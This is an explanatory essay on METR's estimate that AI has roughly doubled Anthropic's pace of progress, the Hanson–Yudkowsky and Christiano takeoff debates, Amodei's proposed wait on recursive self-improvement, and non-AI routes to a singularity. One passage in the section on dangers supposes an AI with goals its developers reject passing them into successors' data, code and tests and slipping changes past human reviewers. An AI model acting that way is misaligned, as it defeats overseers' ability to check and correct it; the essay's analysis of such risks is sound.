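In 2026 Anthropic let METR, the non-profit that measures AI systems' time horizons, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees between 12 August and 29 October and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, which the team did not try itself.

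METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
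| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, a company that used to gain 10 points a year gains 19. The 95 per cent interval makes this estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A different assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

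The overall judgement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests partly on evidence that the public cannot see. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not resolve the question. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the report's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

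METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

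Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up below twofold. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its models were nearing the top scores on its tests.

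Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the threshold. METR's comparison doesn't settle this, because it uses Anthropic's average pace between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline, which may not have been the fastest sustained rate.

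### Eight times the code

Anthropic's own figures are much larger than METR's. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its October securities filing, the company reported that Claude made over 90 per cent of code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

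Tom's Hardware points out that the earlier figures were unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. They also measure quantity, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably not have paid for four years of work on them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of its most important work.

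A simple economic model gives a rough idea of how much extra research the code represents. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has made them faster only at that. If code and other work combine in the same way as compute and labour do when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the research output. Other values of σ lead to nearly the same answer, as long as researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

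| σ between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend the time they save on the other work. Coding must then have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code in the little time left for it. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase.

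The model treats every line of code as equally useful, which is its weak point. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and research output only doubles. If only a third of the new code is useful, output rises about 1.6 times. For the later 45-fold increase in code, the same formula gives a 6.7-fold increase in output. Research output per person is unlikely to have more than doubled from one quarter to the next, so much of the latest code is probably worth little, unless the company changed how it counts code.

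In another estimate, published in September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027. But Anthropic's estimate depends on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. AI may also be taking over the easiest tasks first, in which case its share would grow more slowly once only the harder ones were left.

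### People misjudge their own speed-up

The most direct way to measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the work researchers get done, is to ask the researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

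Fourfold uplift is a very strong claim if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that Anthropic would have to be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do all their work four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Too few people took part, the possible answers were too coarse, and the framing of the questions may have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no". METR still agreed with the report that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but it relied on other evidence.

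METR has good reason to distrust such surveys. In a trial from February to June 2025, it let experienced open-source developers use AI on some tasks and not on others. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, recall that the AI tools slowed these developers down by 20 per cent. The developers thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now, but it shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

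A second trial, which began in August 2025, probably underestimated the benefit of AI. By then many developers refused to take part because they would have to do some of the tasks without AI, and those who gain most from it are probably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Becker and colleagues decided that the results were too unreliable to show AI's current effect and began redesigning the experiment.

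By October 2026, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from AI at about twelve times, on average, in informal emoji polls. METR gave these polls little weight. Even accurate answers would measure how quickly people do their own work, not how quickly the company's models improve.

### Other explanations for the faster progress

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw the figures for Anthropic's training runs and is confident that faster growth in those runs does not explain why the company's models improved faster. The company's other resources may still have contributed, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. If so, much of the speed-up was an ordinary result of spending more money.

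Another possibility is that Anthropic has become better at preparing its models for tests. Training on tasks that resemble the test questions can raise scores more than usefulness. This could explain why the estimate from all developers' models is only 1.4, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the lower estimate the misleading one.

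*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A test that the best models nearly always pass cannot show further gains, so this problem could hide acceleration as easily as tuning models to the tests could create the appearance of it.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the LessWrong forum, raises a more interesting objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In late 2024, the best models' scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. nostalgebraist points out that this was mostly an acceleration by OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and like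 OpenAI's, it sped up once, by a factor of about two. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's might also be the result of reasoning training, which the company may have adopted on a large scale later.

Mowshowitz notes that newer, unreleased models make it hard to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single leap after which progress continued at the old pace, as one could argue from public models alone. Including the unreleased models, he notes, raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But these data do not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, which also predicts a lasting change of pace. The main difference is that a new training method would give a new steady pace, while AI that keeps getting better at research could keep raising it.

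Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing fast, especially while it is selling shares to the public. That is a good reason to discount its own figures, but less of a reason to discount METR's. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions. Anthropic also has a reason not to exaggerate, since reporting a speed-up of twofold or more means admitting that it has crossed its own safety threshold.

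### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated by how much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in four steps:

1. Progress in capability comes from growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's progress has doubled.
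2. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so algorithmic efficiency has to supply all the extra growth. It must be growing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is between 4 and 9 times.
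4. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, keeping it up takes more labour than reaching it did, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

The second step depends on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms. Suppose algorithms and training compute each supplied half of the old pace. If compute's contribution stays the same, doubling the total pace requires algorithms to supply one and a half times the old total, or three times their former contribution. The estimates by Genewein and colleagues, in which compute grew slightly faster than efficiency, would give about 3.2 times.

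Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to everyone at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She stresses that this differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Staff report an uplift of about twelvefold, which she finds encouraging for her estimate, but developers have judged their own speed so badly that this agreement adds little support.

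Her result is very sensitive to the first and third steps. The table is based on the assumption that algorithms and compute previously contributed equally, and it leaves out the fourth step.

| Speed-up in overall progress due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift if labour has half the weight | Labour uplift if labour has a third of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
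| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

A third is the weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to labour. If their weight is right, AI has probably contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks, because an uplift of 18 or 27 is hard to believe while people still do an important part of the work. In one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, extra labour is useless without extra experiments. If that is correct, faster researchers could have doubled the pace only by getting more out of each experiment. Confirming that AI had doubled the pace would therefore be evidence that compute holds research back less than the pessimists expect.

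Unless researchers can drop some of their old tasks, even a tenfold uplift requires that the work they still do at the old speed take at most a tenth of their former working time, and that AI do the rest almost instantly.

### Would the acceleration continue?

Cotra then argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An invented example shows how strong that assumption is. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old speed, and each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed again. The first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three, and the third takes six weeks. Four years' worth arrives in a little over eleven months, and mathematically the whole infinite series adds up to one year. If doubling the speed takes two years' worth of progress, the series adds up to two years instead. If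 the speed stays at double the old pace, the next year brings only two years' worth of progress.

METR's data contain one change of pace, which fits all three cases. The extrapolation to superintelligence also requires several other things to hold:

- AI must be the main cause of the present acceleration.
- Its contribution must grow faster than new ideas become harder to find.
- Experiments and training runs must not impose a minimum generation time that stops the acceleration early. In the first case above, the ninth year's worth of progress would have to arrive in less than a day.
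- The gains must extend beyond tasks with clear answers, because the benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks.

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a much smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. His forecast proved too low, which is a reason to take faster scenarios more seriously, but not to assume that the pace will keep doubling.

The present acceleration is still evidence for a feedback loop. Models have sped up at least some research, which has probably brought forward the next models, and those help more than the last ones did. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, k is the return on reinvested intelligence. The acceleration suggests that k is above zero, but k would have to reach 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

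Cunningham and colleagues calculated that that would require each point on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Suppose uplift rose from four in March to ten in October. If Anthropic's models gained 6 points in that time, each point added about 16 per cent, which is just enough. If they gained 12, each added only about 8 per cent. Both uplift figures are doubtful, so the calculation is not yet conclusive.

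Cotra's fourth step implies that Anthropic could keep progress at twice its former speed only if AI's contribution kept rising, because ideas are getting harder to find and the number of human staff is growing at roughly the old rate. If a doubled pace lasted for several years without extra growth in compute or hiring, that would be good evidence that each model helps more than the last, even if progress never accelerated again.

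People are still needed to develop AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it. Choosing what to do next is another bottleneck. Anthropic looked at 127 moments in which its researchers had already made a good choice, and another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the models' suggestions only about a fifth of the time.

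The work that people still do limits how much faster the loop can go, unless AI takes over that work or helps people do it faster. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted some material, including the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

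## If the loop works, how sudden and how concentrated is the change?

Even if AI is speeding up its own development, it is unclear how fast the change will come or whether one developer will get far ahead of the others. The whole industry might accelerate together, or one company might pull away over many years.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the 2008 blog posts in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about how sudden and concentrated the change would be. They used "foom" to mean a sudden, runaway rise in one system's abilities.

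Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to become good enough at AI design to improve itself. Each improvement would make the next easier to find, and within weeks or even hours the system would be far ahead of everyone else. He pointed out that human inventors have built better tools, but those tools never improved the brains that designed them. An AI could redesign the part of itself that does the thinking, so he thought the gradual, widely shared progress of the past was a poor guide to how AI would advance.

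Hanson expected AI to develop as earlier technologies had. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears, which led to steam engines and then railways. Different people made each invention, building on the earlier ones. Hanson did not rule out very fast growth, but he expected it across the whole economy, with many firms trading and copying improvements. A system working alone would miss most of what the others had learned.

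One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart planned to use his team's tools to build better tools, then use those to build still better ones. The team was years ahead of its time but never gained a runaway lead over the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse did not make Engelbart's brain better at inventing, so the loop was too weak to be a fair test.

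Yudkowsky thought a few deep ideas could make an enormous difference, while Hanson thought ability came mostly from a large stock of knowledge and many modest improvements. Gundlach and colleagues' study of algorithmic progress gives Yudkowsky some support. Most of the efficiency gain they accounted for came from one invention, the transformer, a 2017 network design that most leading language models still use in some form. Since then, reasoning training has been the clearest candidate for another large step. But the transformer needed huge amounts of text and compute to show its full advantage, which fits Hanson's emphasis on knowledge. Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his position in the debate with Hanson had implied.

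They also disagreed about copying. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ so much that rivals could not easily borrow parts from one another, and he thought a leading project might keep its discoveries to itself. So far Hanson has been closer to the truth. Google researchers published the transformer, and Google's competitors adopted it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its training method. Developers can also copy through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

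Copying may get harder if companies keep their best models to themselves. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* compares Anthropic's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026. On the company's version of the Epoch index, the internal models were about 5 points ahead on average, which is probably several months of progress.

Their third disagreement was about whether a small lead would grow. Yudkowsky expected the leader's better AI to find the next improvements sooner than anyone else's. This has not happened yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that the US laboratories usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months (reported in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). METR's figures may be an early sign of change, since they show a larger speed-up for Anthropic's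 models alone than for all developers' models together. If that difference is real and lasts, Anthropic will keep improving its position relative to its rivals, but METR has other explanations for it.

The present industry matches neither Hanson's picture nor Yudkowsky's. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so frontier progress is much more concentrated than Hanson expected, but no company is far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky's firmest prediction concerns AI well above the level of von Neumann, and he is less sure what happens below it, so the close competition of recent years doesn't refute him. Hanson has not been persuaded either. In *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira (2024) reports that Hanson still put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent, while Shapira put it at about 50 per cent.

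### Weak loops before strong ones

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will eventually lead to runaway growth, but he expects people to see it coming:

1. Before developers have an AI that is excellent at improving AI, they will have one that is mediocre at it.
2. They will use the mediocre one, because even a small gain is worth money.
3. Progress will therefore speed up slightly, then noticeably, before it speeds up enormously.

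Christiano turned this into a testable prediction. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19 per cent. The world economy now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, so that doubling has not begun.

Yudkowsky's k, the return on reinvested intelligence, shows why a weak loop should be visible. If people contribute one unit of progress, the loop turns it into k more units, those lead to another k², and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − k) when k is below 1.

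| k | Total progress from each unit that people contribute |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 | unlimited |

If k rises gradually, the loop multiplies progress several times over before it can sustain itself. Physicists in Chicago relied on the same effect in 1942, when they withdrew the last control rod from a nuclear reactor in stages. After each stage the neutron count rose and levelled off, until k passed 1 and the count kept climbing.

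The table gives the order of events but not the time between them. If k rose by 0.1 a year, the loop would take five years to go from doubling progress to sustaining itself. If k rose by 0.1 a month, it would take five months. Christiano's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect warning signs than to expect them long in advance.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. Humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees have hardly any technology despite having similarly structured brains. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technology, so there was no selection pressure to produce a moderately good inventor first. AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so he expects fewer abilities to appear all at once.

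The evidence so far fits Christiano's sequence. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent in 2025, and a year later METR judged that the pace of Anthropic's overall progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that developers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. But outsiders learned how much Anthropic had sped up only because the company gave METR access, so a loop can strengthen gradually and still surprise everyone outside the company.

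Christiano and Yudkowsky also made forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In 2022 Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one, which is weak evidence about how sudden the change would be.

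### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and better algorithms normally triple their software's efficiency each year, which is close to the estimate by Genewein and colleagues. The table shows how far ahead the leader is when both move at the same speed.

| Speed of progress | Leader's advantage, in months of normal progress | Leader's software efficiency, relative to the follower's |
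|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 1.3 times |
| Twice normal | 6 | 1.7 times |
| Ten times normal | 30 | 16 times |

Suppose the follower always stays three months behind the leader. At the normal speed of AI progress, that gap is small enough that a good idea or a larger training run could reverse it. At ten times that speed, three months brings thirty months' worth of normal progress, and the leader could run sixteen AI researchers on the chips the follower needs for one.

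The gap between the leading developer and a follower would open quickly. Suppose the loop multiplies a developer's speed by ten once its AI reaches a certain level, and the follower is three months from that level when the leader reaches it. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at its old speed. The follower then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing unless the leader's speed keeps rising. If the leader reaches a ceiling, the follower catches up three months later.

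Copying would shrink the leader's advantage. If the follower could reproduce every improvement within a month, the leader would never be more than ten months' worth of progress ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about copying matters more as the loop gets faster, because each month of secrecy gives the leader a larger lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack argues that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research, because more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. The paper concludes that the US can probably slow down without losing its lead. In the example, though, software that is sixteen times more efficient would outweigh a ninefold disadvantage in chips. A country with so few chips would struggle to reach ten times normal speed first,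 but it might get there by stealing the software.

### Dangers that do not require infinite growth

In the Forethought paper on growth in rounds, Ord argues that recursive self-improvement could be extremely dangerous just by speeding up progress, even without singular growth.

Faster progress would make each new model a bigger jump. If a company releases a model every three months and progress is ten times as fast, each release brings what used to be thirty months of progress. That is about the time between the first version of ChatGPT and the models of mid-2025. Society learned a good deal from the faults of the models released in between, but with such large jumps, the intermediate models would never reach the public. The company could keep the jumps small by releasing a model every nine days, but then people would have only nine days to learn from each one.

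Ord also expects the loop to speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. AI can help with safety research, and Anthropic's agents did better than human researchers on one safety problem with a clear score. But much safety work is harder to score, and companies and legislatures would still need time to deliberate even if AI research became ten times as fast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise argues that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

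A flaw could also spread from one model to all its successors. An AI that does most of the work on the next model can influence the next model's training data, code and tests. If that AI has goals its developers would reject, it could deliberately pass them on, and each successor could do the same. Today people check much of this work, so such an AI would have to get its changes past them.

Finally, Ord thinks a wider gap between the leader and its rivals makes it more likely that one winner takes everything. That prospect could increase the other dangers, because companies that expect the first to win will be less willing to stop and check their models.

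### Amodei's proposed wait

Many safeguards would be useful even if AI never helped to build another AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law with five parts. Four are safeguards of this kind: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. The fifth, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would have no purpose without a loop.

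Amodei suggests that a company that trains a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones should have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future frontier models. He would let a government agency lengthen the wait. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

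The wait sets a legal minimum on the generation time, which rules out singular growth but not very fast growth. If training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. If every round doubled capability, the yearly increase would be at most 16-fold, 64-fold and 67-million-fold, respectively.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be so short because a company would keep doing research with its previous model during the wait, losing only the extra help the new one would have given. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates similar delays for two earlier milestones.

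| Wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of figures come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and his figures for the longer wait rest on generous assumptions: that the wait starts in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement. Even so, 126 days is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei's September essay hoped to gain.

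The wait would matter more if each model were a much better researcher than the last, because using the old one in the meantime would then slow research more. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, and the comparison is fair in that the wait has little effect on a weak loop and a larger effect on a strong one.

Lifland supports the wait but wants it longer. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, more than the US lead over China allows, so he wants a pause and an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

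Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. If six more generations remained before people lost control, the waits would add only 84 days. He also thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its competitors do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between the 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to investors and competition. If only one company waited 90 days, it could lose much of a three-month lead, whereas a law would make its US rivals wait too.

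Other critics think the plan goes too far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models cannot. This objection is stronger against compulsory testing than against the wait, which would cost a small company nothing unless it was building frontier models. Parekh notes that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

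A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, if the law compared each model only with the one before it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains would add up. The company would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the version's weights, and the wait would start on that date. Training could continue during the wait, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

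Brinton suggests a simpler rule under which companies may use only publicly released models for their own research. A company then couldn't hide a much stronger AI researcher from the public, but it would have a reason to release models too early.

A limit on compute would slow research whether people or AI did it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend at most 15 per cent of their compute on improving capabilities. It roughly estimates that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such a cap as about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better. It favours combining them, because a cap slows research at once and a lag does more in the long term.

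## What would a singularity look like without recursive self-improvement?

If AI systems never become able to design their successors, or the gains from doing so fade after a few rounds, human affairs could still change beyond ordinary prediction. Several other routes lead to very fast change, and they differ mainly in what drives it.

### Kurzweil's curves and Vinge's other minds

Kurzweil's route doesn't depend on any single invention. Kurzweil (2004) argued in *Kurzweil's Law* that evolution and technology both use the best methods of one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. This is a feedback loop, but it runs through a whole civilisation. For example, faster computers help chemists find better materials, which engineers use to build faster computers.

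Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the time. That is roughly the result if every decade, including the first, runs at twice the pace of the one before:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay critical of Kurzweil, reports that he predicts an AI will be able to do everything a person can by 2029. He expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines.

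The forecast depends on the pace of progress continuing to double across many technologies at once, and rapid progress in one does not by itself speed up the others. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. Over the same period, the world economy kept growing by roughly 3 per cent a year.

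Vinge described four routes to minds more intelligent than any person, and only one of them is AI in the usual sense. He thought that large computer networks might also "wake up" together with their users, that people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or that biologists might improve the brain. He called the routes that work through people and their tools "intelligence amplification", and expected it to be much easier than building AI from nothing because human brains have already solved the hardest problems. In 1993, he guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

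He also suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Such teams did well for some years, until chess programs became so strong that a human partner added little. The same may happen with other kinds of amplification, since only the computer improves every year. Biological enhancement would improve the person, but slowly. If each round takes 25 years, because children have to grow up before they can do research, only four rounds fit in a century.

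These routes replace only the first step of an intelligence explosion. Vinge expected superhuman minds of any origin to create even more intelligent ones, at shorter and shorter intervals. Without superhuman minds, he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how progress might stall instead. In his "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario, large software projects keep failing, so nobody can make good use of faster hardware. Demand for it falls, chipmakers slow down, and Moore's law ends well before chips reach a physical limit. Vinge still thought a singularity was the most likely future that avoided catastrophe.

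Software has gone much better than that, but his mechanism could still apply to AI. Companies buy more chips each year because they expect better models to pay for them. If models stopped improving, investors might stop funding the hardware, so a failed software loop could also slow progress in chips.

### Hanson's record of past jumps

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson starts from economic history, dividing the human past into three eras of fairly steady growth separated by two sudden jumps.

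| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed relative to the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60–250 times |

The last row divides 15 years by the two earlier factors. Hanson's own figure is a week to a month, which better fits his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). That paper fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In the version Hanson preferred, industry is still taking over from farming and its underlying doubling time is about six years. A jump of the usual size would cut that to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

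Hanson also fitted a simpler version, in which the next doubling time could be anything from two and a half weeks to four years. Its average error was 1.8 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for the version he preferred, so the data give little reason to choose one over the other. He had 54 data points, and he and his sources inferred the older ones from guesses about population. His preferred version also implied that the next jump should already have happened, in 1976 or 1996. The record is a good reason not to assume that today's growth rate is permanent, but two jumps are far too few to estimate how large a third would be.

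Hanson has a better argument for why a jump could happen. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so the only invention that could speed up the whole economy is one that replaces human labour. His candidate is the emulated brain, or "em". Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, model how each part responds to signals, and run the result on a computer. The em would be no more intelligent than the person they scanned. The first might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands.

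Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) explains why copying matters so much. Today, factories can turn out machines quickly, but nobody can turn out skilled workers quickly, so extra machines bring diminishing returns. If labour earns two-thirds of income, the standard formula for output is

output = technology × machines^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 per cent. If factories can also make the workers, both inputs double and so does output. The larger economy can then double both again, so output grows exponentially even if technology never improves. How fast it grows depends on how long the machines take to pay for and build their own replacements.

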